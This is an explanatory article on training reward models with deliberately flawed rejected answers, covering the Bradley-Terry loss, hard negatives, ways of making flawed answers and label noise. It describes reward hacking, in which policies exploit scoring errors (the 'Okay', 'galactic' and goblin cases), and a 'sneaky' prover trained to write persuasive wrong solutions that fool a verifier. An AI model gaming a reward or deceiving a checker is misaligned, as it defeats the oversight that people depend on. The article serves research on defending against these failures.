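# Training reward models on deliberately flawed responses

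## Why would anyone train a reward model on deliberately bad answers?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Developers use that number to train a language model to write answers that score higher. The reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the worse one marked "rejected". Ordinarily, language models write both answers, and a person or another model picks the better one.

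Some developers add pairs of answers in which the worse one is deliberately flawed. They take a good answer and insert a wrong figure, cut it off halfway, pad it, or cite sources that don't exist. This synthetic flawed response becomes the rejected answer in the pair. Why this might help depends on what happens to a reward model's mistakes when another model is trained against it.

### How a policy finds the reward model's mistakes

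The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In this last step the language model is called the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

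One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares answers to the same prompt. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had their policy write 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average score, and the update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose three answers in a group of four score 1.0 and the fourth scores 1.4, only because it opens with a word that the reward model overrates. The average is 1.1, so the fourth answer has an advantage of +0.3 and the others have −0.1 each. The policy shifts towards the fourth answer, including its opening word, just as much as it would if the extra 0.4 had come from answering better.

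Over many rounds, this amounts to a search for scoring errors. It leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of answering better. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explains why the problem tends to appear late. At first, answers that score higher are also better. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is least reliable. Lambert points out that this differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its task, whereas a policy that hacks its reward does get better at earning the score, which was an imperfect target from the start.

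Baldo and colleagues trained a policy for clinical counselling on a reward model's score alone. The score rose throughout the run, but quality on an external benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A second policy, which wrote short stories, ended up using the word "galactic" in nearly all of them, whatever the prompt.

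Commercial products are also affected. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Users who had selected that personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, and these contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". But the metaphors also spread to answers written without that personality.

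To limit how much a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. This KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, but it doesn't correct the errors. Mathematics and programming allow a more thorough solution because a program can check the final answer or run the code, and such checks have largely replaced preference-based reward models there. No such program exists for counselling, fiction and most ordinary conversation, so these tasks still benefit from a reward model with fewer errors. Training on deliberately flawed responses is one attempt to build one.

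### The Bradley-Terry loss and the case for hard negatives

Most reward models that output a single score learn by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the strengths of two competitors into a probability that one beats the other. If each answer has a positive strength p, the chosen answer wins with probability p(chosen) / (p(chosen) + p(rejected)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, and dividing through by the numerator gives

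P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)) = σ(δ), where δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

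L = −log σ(δ).

The derivative of the loss with respect to δ is σ(δ) − 1, which equals −σ(−δ). The gradient on a pair is therefore proportional to σ(−δ), the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong ordering.

For a prompt asking for a short account of a historical treaty, a correct chosen answer could be paired with three different rejected answers.

| Rejected answer | δ | Weight σ(−δ) |
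|---|---|---|
| Off the topic altogether | 5 | about 0.007 |
| Fluent, with one wrong date | 0.2 | about 0.45 |
| One wrong date, in a longer and more confident text | −1 | about 0.73 |

The reward model learns almost nothing from the off-topic answer, because it already ranks it far below the good one. One pair at δ = 0.2 has as much weight as 67 pairs at δ = 5. The third pair, which the reward model ranks the wrong way round, has the most weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this factor as an implicit form of hard-example mining, and *APLOT* (2025) reaches the same result for a variant of the loss that demands a minimum gap between the scores. How easy a pair is depends on the current state of the model. Early in training, most pairs are near δ = 0 and the model learns something from all of them. The crude pairs quickly lose most of their weight, so the model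 soon learns little more from a dataset made up of them.

A hard negative is a rejected answer that the reward model finds difficult to tell from a good one. The idea comes from earlier work on representations, where a model learns to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. In that setting, *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) used the term for points that are difficult to distinguish from a reference point. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) found in an image-recognition experiment that the model needed the hardest 5% or so of the negatives and could do without the rest. But the very hardest negatives did harm, apparently because too many of them belonged to the same class as the reference item and so were not really negatives. Flawed answers carry the same risk, since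 a rejected answer can be hard to tell from a good one because it is actually good.

The weight σ(−δ) is also only part of the gradient. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the gradient also depends on the distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. For the final scoring layer, the size of the update is exactly the product of the weight and this distance, and for the layers beneath it the product sets an upper bound. Two answers that differ by a single wrong digit have nearly the same representation, so most of the update cancels out, even if the model ranks them wrongly. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the pairs that test reasoning were closest together and produced the weakest gradients. Dividing each pair's loss by the distance (relative to a running average) raised accuracy on those pairs by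 more than 5%. This is a problem for planted flaws, because the cleanest way to plant one is to change as little as possible, and with the ordinary loss the model may learn least from the pairs that are best in principle.

Other results also suggest that hard pairs need care. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that score each step of a solution, reports that pairs ranked the wrong way round are often the most unstable early in training, so it introduces the easier ones first. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one experiment, 5,000 pairs with a wide gap in quality scores produced a better policy than 5,000 pairs with a narrow one. This bears on reward models only indirectly, and the paper argues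 for handling the narrow pairs differently rather than dropping them, but it is still a reason to be cautious about applying the table above directly.

### What ordinary preference data leave out

Difficulty is not the whole case. Even a very large set of ordinary pairs can lack the comparisons that a reward model needs.

If the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one, a rule that scores quality and a rule that counts words will both rank every pair correctly. No amount of training on these pairs can reveal which rule the reward model has learned. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls this "reward confusion", meaning that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward function from wrong alternatives. Real data show a weaker form of this pattern. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting habits, agreement with the user and the opening words of an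 answer among the things known to sway the people who label pairs.

Even a correlation well short of perfect can mislead a reward model. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden factor drives both the quality of an answer's content and its length, while human preference depends on content alone. The reward model gets the exact length but only a noisy measurement of content quality. Ordinary regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect on preference is zero. This happens because length supplies some of the information about quality that the noisy measurement loses. A policy can raise its score by about 5.3 by padding an answer by ten units, without improving the content.

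Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not remove the 0.53, because the new pairs would have the same correlation between length and preference. Pairs that match a long, worse answer with a short, better one would help, but they are rare if longer answers usually win, so someone has to make them. The same is true of pairs that match a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one.

### Missing a defect and rewarding an irrelevant feature

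A reward model can misjudge an answer in two ways, and the planted flaw has to suit the kind of failure. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates an answer's quality at its task from its other features, such as length, tone and layout. An error of judgement is a wrong estimate of the quality, caused by lack of knowledge or weak reasoning. A bias is a systematic change in the verdict when those other features change but the quality does not.

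In their example of an error, one answer says the square root of 36 is 6, because 6 times 6 is 36, and the other says it is 7, because 7 times 7 is 36. The two answers are similar in style, so a reward model that scores the second one higher has missed the arithmetic error. Their example of bias pairs the statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." If a reward model ranks the plain versions correctly but reverses the ranking when "undoubtedly" is added, the tone caused the reversal.

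The two failures can be measured separately. Zhou and colleagues took preference pairs, rewrote or relabelled them so that an irrelevant feature favoured the worse answer, and counted how many correct verdicts turned wrong. Two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but the first lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts after the change and the second lost 11.4%. The simulation above suggests that the failures still contribute to each other, since length would have received no weight if content had been measured exactly.

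Planted factual errors, broken reasoning steps and missing parts address errors of judgement. The two answers are roughly alike in style but differ in substance, so the reward model can lower its loss only by detecting the defect. Padding, flattery and unearned confidence address biases, provided that the answer containing them really is worse. If the answers are equally good, developers can instead use a tie pair, which trains the reward model to give both the same score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides its synthetic data in the same way, with some pairs to teach sensitivity to real quality and others to teach indifference to everything else. An invented citation addresses both errors of judgement and biases, because it is a real defect that looks like a merit. A flaw aimed at one failure can also worsen the other. For example, an answer with its ending removed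 is shorter than the intact one, so a reward model trained only on such pairs could do well by rewarding length.

All of this assumes that developers know which flaws to plant. Anyone listing flaws in advance would include wrong facts, padding and flattery, but would be very unlikely to include "galactic" or goblins. A policy finds its exploits by search, and even when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on exploits that a policy had used, the next policy hacked it in mostly new ways. The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether flaws planted in advance teach a reward model to penalise the flaws that a policy later exploits. The reward model might learn only to recognise the listed flaws, or it might learn to weigh the substance of an answer above its appearance, in which case some of the benefit should carry over to exploits that nobody foresaw.

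## How are flawed answers made?

Suppose a user writes, "Museum tickets cost £12, and children pay half price. What do two adults and three children pay?" A good answer is, "Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24. A child's ticket costs £12 ÷ 2 = £6, so three children pay 3 × £6 = £18. The total is £24 + £18 = £42."

To make a preference pair, a developer needs a good answer and a worse one. A short program can damage the good answer in a fraction of a second, a language model can write a bad answer on request, and a person can invent a mistake that neither the program nor the model would have produced. The flawed answers differ in how closely they resemble real mistakes and in how sure the developer can be that they are worse than the good one.

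### Editing the answer by rule

The cheapest method is a program that applies a fixed edit to a good answer. It can swap an operator, a number or an entity, delete a step, or stop the text early. On the museum answer, these edits give:

- Operator: "Together that is £24 − £18 = £42."
- Number: "Together that is £24 + £18 = £47."
- Entity, with "adult" and "child" exchanged throughout: "Two children pay 2 × £12 = £24. An adult's ticket costs £12 ÷ 2 = £6, so three adults pay 3 × £6 = £18. Together that is £24 + £18 = £42."
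- Deleted step: "Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24. Together that is £24 + £18 = £42."
- Truncation: the answer breaks off after "A child's ticket costs £12 ÷ 2 = £6, so three".

Only the number swap produces a wrong total. The operator swap leaves a false equation, the entity swap charges children the full price, and the deletion leaves the £18 unexplained, but the final price is still right in all three cases because the program changes one piece of text without recalculating the rest. A program that did recalculate could turn "2 × £12" into "2 + £12" and carry the £14 through to a total of £32, but it would have to parse the arithmetic, and most answers contain none. Whether the edited answer is really worse therefore depends on what the reward model is supposed to judge. A false equation is a clear flaw for a process reward model, which scores each step, but may not count as one for a reward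 model meant to judge only the final price.

Rules are also useful when models make too few mistakes. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step of a maths solution by how much it raises the probability of the right final answer compared with wrong ones, which requires wrong answers. They sampled four per problem from a language model, but when the model kept answering correctly on easy problems, they made them by swapping an operator or flipping a sign. They used these wrong answers to label steps, never as the rejected half of a pair.

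Rule-based edits can also damage texts much longer than a sum. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs that tests how well reward models judge agents. Agents are language models that carry out a task over several turns by calling tools. Each pair contains two trajectories, which are full records of the messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The flawed trajectories come from three sources: mistakes that models made on their own, rule-based edits, and small edits by a language model.

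For the rule-based source, Wang and colleagues wrote templates that drop or swap a constraint such as a budget, replace an entity with a similar one, or repeat a failed tool call unchanged. They discarded an edited trajectory if the edit changed the user's request, clashed with the recorded tool outputs in an unintended way, or left a difference in length or formatting that made the pair trivial to judge. In six of the benchmark's seven groups, the average lengths of the preferred and rejected trajectories are within about 5% of each other. In the seventh group, on refusing unsafe requests, rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens (word fragments) and preferred ones 1,219. Refusals are naturally shorter than harmful replies, so a judge could score somewhat higher in that group just by favouring shorter trajectories.

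The natural mistakes came from running each task repeatedly with different models, system prompts and random seeds. These runs supply about 70% of all trajectories in the benchmark, including both good and bad ones, while model edits supply 22% and rules supply 8%. The imbalance is deliberate, because forcing rare categories up to equal size tended to produce flawed trajectories that were uninformative or easy to recognise. Natural mistakes are realistic by definition, but developers can't choose which ones they get. A developer who wanted a wrong answer to the museum question could sample a current model many times and get the correct answer, £42, every time.

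### Asking a model to plant one named flaw

Unlike the simple program, a language model can change one thing and adjust everything that depends on it. If it is told to ignore one condition in the user's question, it might write, "Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24, and three children pay 3 × £12 = £36. Together that is £60." The calculation is consistent, and the answer has the same tone and nearly the same length as the good one. The two are close to a minimal pair, which is a pair of answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one flaw.

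*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this for mathematics called error-injected self-editing. The method samples five solutions to a problem from a model and picks one with the right final answer. The same model then edits each step with one of three operations. In the museum answer, a "replace" edit could turn "3 × £6 = £18" into "3 × £6 = £16", a "swap" edit could turn "£12 ÷ 2" into "2 ÷ £12", and a "delete" edit could drop the £18 from the final sum. Around ten tokens change in each step, and a filter removes pairs that differ too much. Most of the editing prompts end with "Do not state that errors have been made", since the model might well point out the errors otherwise.

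The method is fairly realistic because Xu and colleagues based its errors on mistakes they found in models' own solutions: miscalculations, wrong substitutions, missing terms, wrong order and wrong symbols. These types accounted for about 75% of the errors that Qwen2-7B, a small open model, made on MATH, a set of competition problems. It is less certain that every edited step is wrong, because the researchers did not check the edits one by one. They reasoned that changing almost any number or symbol makes a piece of mathematics wrong. That is usually true, but swapping the terms of "2 × £12" gives "£12 × 2", which is just as correct.

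The experiment trained a policy on the edited pairs with direct preference optimisation, so it does not show what a reward model would learn from them. Adding the edited pairs to ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MATH by about 1.8 percentage points. A generic prompt to introduce some error gave 59.7% accuracy, almost the same as the 59.9% from prompts that named specific errors. When a single type of error dominated the training data, accuracy was between 58.6% and 59.0%. With 5,000 test problems, gaps of about a point could be chance, but the results give no reason to concentrate on one kind of flaw. Qwen2-7B did best with one edited step per problem and got worse as the number rose.

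The model edits in Plan-RewardBench follow stricter rules. Wang and colleagues started from the highest-scoring trajectories and had a model rewrite only the text that the assistant shows the user, leaving the recorded tool calls and outputs unchanged. They designed each edit to introduce one failure, such as continuing to plan around a requirement that the user had since changed. Because the original request and the tool outputs are still in the record, a judge can often find the flaw by comparing the text with them, without outside knowledge. The comparison is still hard. The best evaluator they tested averaged 69.96% on the benchmark, where guessing would give 50%, though the benchmark includes natural mistakes as well as planted ones.

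### Writing a bad answer from scratch, or a good answer to another question

A developer can also ask a model to write a convincing wrong answer without starting from a good one. For the museum question, it might produce, "Half-price entry applies to one child per paying adult. Your two adults cover two of the children at £6 each, and the third pays the full £12, so the total is £24 + £12 + £12 = £48." The arithmetic is correct and the rule is plausible for a museum, but the model made the rule up.

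Answers like this can be as fluent and confident as a policy's ordinary answers. However, the developer has little control over which mistake appears, and the flawed and correct answers differ in wording, structure and often length as well as in correctness. The reward model could learn any of these differences.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) produce flawed answers without asking a model for a bad one. They show a model the user's instruction with a good answer and have it write a second instruction that is closely related but different in meaning. The model then answers the second instruction as well as it can, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the first. In the museum case, the second instruction could be, "How can a family with three children save money on museum tickets?" A good reply would be, "Look for a family ticket, which often costs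 less than separate ones. Many museums also have free days, and booking online can save a little more." This advice is sensible but doesn't tell the user what five tickets cost.

One experiment compared the similar-instruction method with directly requesting a bad answer, using the same set of about 20,000 reasoning instructions from real conversations with ChatGPT. Both methods supplied training data for a judge, a model that compares two answers in writing and then gives a verdict. The judge scored 75.4 on RewardBench before training, 80.7 after training on the directly prompted bad answers, and 83.8 with the similar-instruction method (83.5 to 83.9 in the paper's tables).

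Both kinds of flawed answer improved the judge, but answering the wrong question improved it by about three points more. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a model told to write badly does so in a distinctive style, which the judge can learn to recognise without weighing the content. A model answering a different question writes normally, so its text lacks that style. The gain from answering the wrong question was uneven. Although all the training instructions were reasoning tasks, the judge's score rose most on safety, from 69.2 to 84.2, and on hard chat questions, from 58.9 to 70.6, while on reasoning it rose only from 78.5 to 81.6. The comparison is from 2024 and covers a single judge, so it is weak evidence about reward models that output only a score.

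The method fails when the two instructions are too similar. In one training example printed in the paper, the user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers correctly say about 35%. The judge finds no error in either, but prefers the first on the grounds that "percentage difference" is a more specific term than "percentage calculation". Wang and colleagues' filter can miss such cases. It kept a pair only if at least one of 15 sampled verdicts agreed with the intended label, and when two answers are equally good, some verdict will probably agree by luck. The same could easily happen with the museum question if the model rewrote it as "How much would a family of two adults and three children spend on tickets?" and correctly answered £42.

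### Training a flaw writer to fool a verifier

A model that only follows a prompt gets no information about which of its flaws a reward model would miss. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) supplied that information through reinforcement learning in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They wanted to train models whose solutions are easy to check, but their procedure also produces a flaw writer, a model that writes flawed responses for other models to learn from.

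The experiment used school-level word problems. The verifier works as a reward model. It scores solutions and learns from pairs of right and wrong ones with the Bradley-Terry loss. The prover is a larger model that writes solutions in one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky". In the sneaky role, it is prompted to write a detailed, coherent solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Each round begins by training a new verifier on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A new prover then trains against this verifier, which stays fixed.

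The reward trains the sneaky prover to write solutions that are wrong but persuasive. For a batch of solutions to one problem, let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the batch average. If V′ is positive, a wrong solution gets a reward of V′ and a correct one gets −V′. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. Suppose four sneaky solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the second is correct. The average is 0.5, so the rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. Training therefore shifts the prover towards the first solution, which is wrong and has the highest verifier score.

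On the museum question, a sneaky prover in an early round might write, "There are 5 people, and 5 × £12 = £50. Half of £50 is £30, so they pay £30." After several rounds it might write, "Two adults pay 2 × £12 = £24. The children pay half as much, which is £12. Together that is £36." The second answer's arithmetic is correct, and its only mistake is taking "half price" to mean half of the adults' total.

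The solutions that Kirchner and colleagues print show a similar change. One from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. One from a later round correctly sets up a problem about buying paint but makes one division error, getting 3.25 instead of 2.875 for 1,150 ÷ 400, so the buyer pays for four gallons when three would be enough. But progress was uneven, and in another late example November has 11 days.

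To measure the trend, they used a small classifier that tried to tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones. Its accuracy came close to 1 (perfect separation) by the end of the first round and stayed near 0.5 (guessing) throughout the last. This shows that sneaky solutions stopped looking different from helpful ones, but not that their errors got smaller. GPT-4's piece-by-piece ratings of each solution are better evidence about the errors. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low, as expected if the flaw shrank to a small part of an otherwise sound solution. People also caught fewer of the flaws in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected it. The paper shows the GPT-4 ratings and the human results only as graphs.

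The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with newly trained provers, including one that had no role and was rewarded only for a high score, as in ordinary reward hacking. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller remained vulnerable to some of them until the fifth round. These results give some support to the idea that deliberate flaws can protect against later exploits, although these flaws came from repeated searches against the verifier rather than a list drawn up in advance.

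The procedure is also sensitive to the reward and to the verifier's size. In one variant, the sneaky prover received a fixed penalty for every correct solution and the verifier's score for every wrong one. The two roles then developed distinct styles that the classifier could tell apart in every round, and the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to find an exploit. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable.

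### Having people plant the flaws

A maths teacher who wanted to fool someone with the museum question might write, "Adults pay £12 and children pay £6, which averages £9 a ticket. There are five of you, so the total is 5 × £9 = £45." The answer is only £3 out, and people really make this error. The average would be £9 only if there were as many adults as children.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, used specialists in this way to build datasets that test whether models can find errors. For one dataset, they took very hard science questions and had GPT-4 draft an argument for a wrong option. Experts, most of them with doctorates, then revised the drafts to deceive a non-expert, even one with time to search the internet. They reworked 165 drafts and accepted 33 unchanged, so the experts saw a need to improve five out of six. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model's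 drafts would probably need less correction. In 19 cases the researchers changed the answer options, most often because even the experts could not build a good enough deceptive argument for the existing ones.

Two of the other datasets give an idea of how often a model fails to plant a proper flaw. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert an error into each of 187 expert solutions to university-level problems, then reviewed the results by hand and kept 95. They discarded some because the original data was faulty and others because GPT-4 had not planted the error sensibly. Four of the 95 still reached the right final answer by coincidence. Programming problems were simpler to check. They ran each corrupted program on the original test cases and kept it only if the tests confirmed the bug.

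People can also write the flaws themselves, without a model drafting them first. According to Recchia and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues (2024) hired contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, then used the results to train models that criticise code. The drawback is the expert time this takes. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians who answered an exam question and assessed a model's long answer to it reported a median of 29 minutes per question. They were judging mistakes rather than inventing them, but at that pace 10,000 answers would take more than 4,800 hours.

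### Choosing between the methods

None of these papers compares all six methods, so the ratings in this table are judgements from the evidence above.

| Method | Cost | Control over the flaw | Realism | Certainty that the answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by rule | Almost nothing | Exact | Low, since edits often leave contradictions | High for a changed final figure, low for a deleted step |
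| Model rewrite with one named flaw | One model call | High | Good if the flaws come from real errors | Fairly high |
| Wrong answer from scratch | One model call | Low | Fluent, but the model may write in an unusual manner | Moderate |
| Good answer to a similar instruction | One model call | Low, and the flaw is always missing the point | Natural prose | Moderate, and poor if the instructions are too close |
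| Trained flaw writer | Several rounds of reinforcement learning | Low | High, as the flaws are ones that a verifier misses | Very high if a program can check the answer |
| People | Up to half an hour or more of expert time | High | High | High, especially after a second opinion |

The cost column covers only the making of the flawed answer, and checking it can cost more. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of calls to judge models that Plan-RewardBench needs:

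calls ≈ S × N × J + S × P × J′

Here S is the number of tasks, N the number of candidate trajectories per task, J the number of judges that score each candidate, P the number of pairs per task, and J′ the number of judges that check each finished pair. A task with eight natural runs, three rule-based edits and two model edits has 13 candidates. If three judges score each candidate and one further judge checks each of four pairs, the task needs 13 × 3 + 4 = 43 judge calls. The three rule-based edits are made without model calls, but scoring them takes nine of the 43. A developer who plans to check every flawed answer therefore saves less by using rules than the table suggests.

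Control and realism are harder to combine. When developers name the flaw to insert, they know how the two answers differ and can check whether the reward model has learned to detect that flaw. But the flaws they choose are only as good as their guess about what a policy will do. With a trained flaw writer, they don't have to guess, because it searches for wrong answers that score highly, much as a policy searches for high scores.

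The flaw writer works best on tasks where a program can check the final answer, but it is least needed there because the program can reward the policy directly. Kirchner and colleagues used such a program to identify the wrong solutions to reward. Without one, a flaw writer could raise its reward by writing better answers, which would then be labeled as rejected in the training data.

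## How do you make sure a flawed answer is really worse, and hard to spot?

A flawed answer must be worse than the good answer, or the reward model will learn the wrong preference from the pair. It must also be hard to spot, because the model learns almost nothing from an easy pair. These requirements conflict, since the harder it is to find a flaw in an answer, the more likely it is that the answer has no real flaw. The usual way to find hard pairs is to look for ones that an existing model ranks the wrong way round, but this also finds pairs with wrong labels.

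A flaw writer can fail either check. If it is told to make the museum answer slightly worse, it might cut the line that works out the price of a child's ticket. The total is still £42, and some readers would prefer the shorter version. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), which has models reconstruct the reasoning behind students' wrong answers, describes the opposite failure as "correct-then-fudge". In one example, the model correctly reaches 18, then changes it to 36 without justification because 36 is the wrong answer it has to produce. That answer is certainly worse, but it is easy to reject because it contradicts itself.

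### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose that a share e of the pairs have the wrong label, and that the reward model cannot tell these pairs from the others. Let δ be the score of the truly better answer minus the score of the worse one. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then

L(δ) = −(1 − e) log σ(δ) − e log σ(−δ).

Its derivative is σ(δ) − (1 − e), which is zero when

δ = log((1 − e) / e).

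This best-fitting margin is about 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong and about 3.9 when 2% are. With no wrong labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At a margin of 2.2, each wrong label has a weight of 0.9 and each right one has a weight of 0.1, so the two balance when there are nine times as many right labels, as there are when 10% are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula for edited image captions, where a label is wrong if the original caption was already false and the edit corrects it.

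The reward model still ranks the answers correctly as long as e is below one half. But a policy's training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the reward model scores a confident tone 3 points too high, a policy can raise its score by adding that tone along with a flaw that lowers the score by 2.2 points, but not with one that lowers it by 3.9.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped in a random share of the pairs. The average margin halved at 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Even before any swaps, the dataset's researchers and annotators chose the same answer only 63% of the time. If the other 37% count as wrong labels, the formula predicts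 that the margin halves when about 25% of labels are swapped, between the two measured values.

This barely showed in accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped. Wu then used each reward model for best-of-N selection, picking from up to 64 answers to a prompt, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the scores the corrupted model gave them kept rising as the number of answers grew. Its scores had also become more closely related to answer length.

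Label errors do the most damage on hard comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random label noise hurt the difficult chat and reasoning categories of RewardBench more than safety. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that reward models with a single numerical output are highly vulnerable to flipped labels, but that its own generative reward model reached higher peak performance with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than with none. The paper attributes this to mild noise stopping the model from settling on superficial patterns. Even if that is right, it applies to one training method and is a weak reason to leave known errors in a dataset.

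### Why difficulty filtering concentrates the wrong labels

Difficulty filtering keeps only the pairs that an existing model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. This avoids wasting computation on easy pairs. But when the model's prediction conflicts with a label, either one may be wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label, and a filtering model ranks 80% of pairs correctly whether or not their labels are right. The model disagrees with the label on 190 of the 950 correctly labeled pairs (the 20% it misjudges) and on 40 of the 50 mislabeled pairs (the 80% it judges correctly). Keeping only these disagreements leaves 230 pairs and raises the share with the wrong label from 5% to about 17%. The best-fitting margin drops from 2.9 to 1.6.

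A more accurate filtering model makes the problem worse:

| Filtering model's true accuracy | Pairs kept out of 1,000 | Wrong labels among them | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 410 | 7% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 230 | 17% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 140 | 32% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 95 | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the filtering model is wrong as often as the labels are, so neither answer in a kept pair is more likely to be the better one. These figures assume that the model is equally accurate on both groups. But many wrong labels probably belong to pairs of almost equally good answers, where the model's ranking is close to chance. If the model were right half the time on the wrongly labelled pairs and 80% of the time on the rest, it would keep 25 of the 50 wrong labels, and they would make up about 12% of the filtered set.

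Wrong labels also do more harm on hard pairs. When Wu swapped labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly vanished, but swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

Ordinary preference data give some idea of how often a disputed label is wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and set aside 14 million after checking the labels against reward models and language-model judges. Liu and colleagues then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the discarded pairs and added pairs from this pool to the training data. The reward model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which would be surprising if most of the original labels had been right. They still sought out difficult examples by looking for new pairs similar to those their reward model had misjudged,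 but before training on these pairs, they had language models relabel them, guided by examples that people had checked.

The order of the two checks matters too. *R3* (2025), which trains reward models that explain their scores, started with about 20,000 examples and dropped those where the model writing the explanations had predicted the wrong score. From the remaining 14,000, it dropped those that a small model got right five times out of five, leaving 4,000. In the example above, suppose a separate checker with 95% accuracy first removes every pair whose label it disagrees with, leaving about 902 right labels and 2 or 3 wrong ones. The 80% filter then keeps about 180 right labels and 2 wrong ones, so only about 1% are wrong. This works only if the checker and the filtering model make different mistakes. If they tend to get the same pairs wrong, the checker removes the hard pairs that the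 filter is meant to keep.

Some pairs are correctly labelled but too hard to be useful. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that overly difficult examples can make a policy worse under direct preference optimisation, and that larger models can benefit from harder examples. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* cites contrary evidence that removing difficult pairs hurt performance on tests of truthfulness. Neither result concerns a separate reward model, but both are reasons to test a filtered set against an unfiltered one of the same size.

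### Checking that the flaw is real

The simplest remedy is to have a second model check the first one's work. For *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), GPT-4.1 inserted errors into solutions and Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed that they led to wrong answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used three automatic filters on errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted. The flawed text had to stay within 15% of the original's length, avoid giveaway phrases such as "I made a mistake", and end with a wrong final answer. On law school admission test questions, 96.6% of the flawed texts met the length limit. Only 54.6% did on graduate-level science questions, because the model sometimes had to restructure a long derivation to carry the error through. A strict length limit therefore removes many flaws that affect a whole argument.

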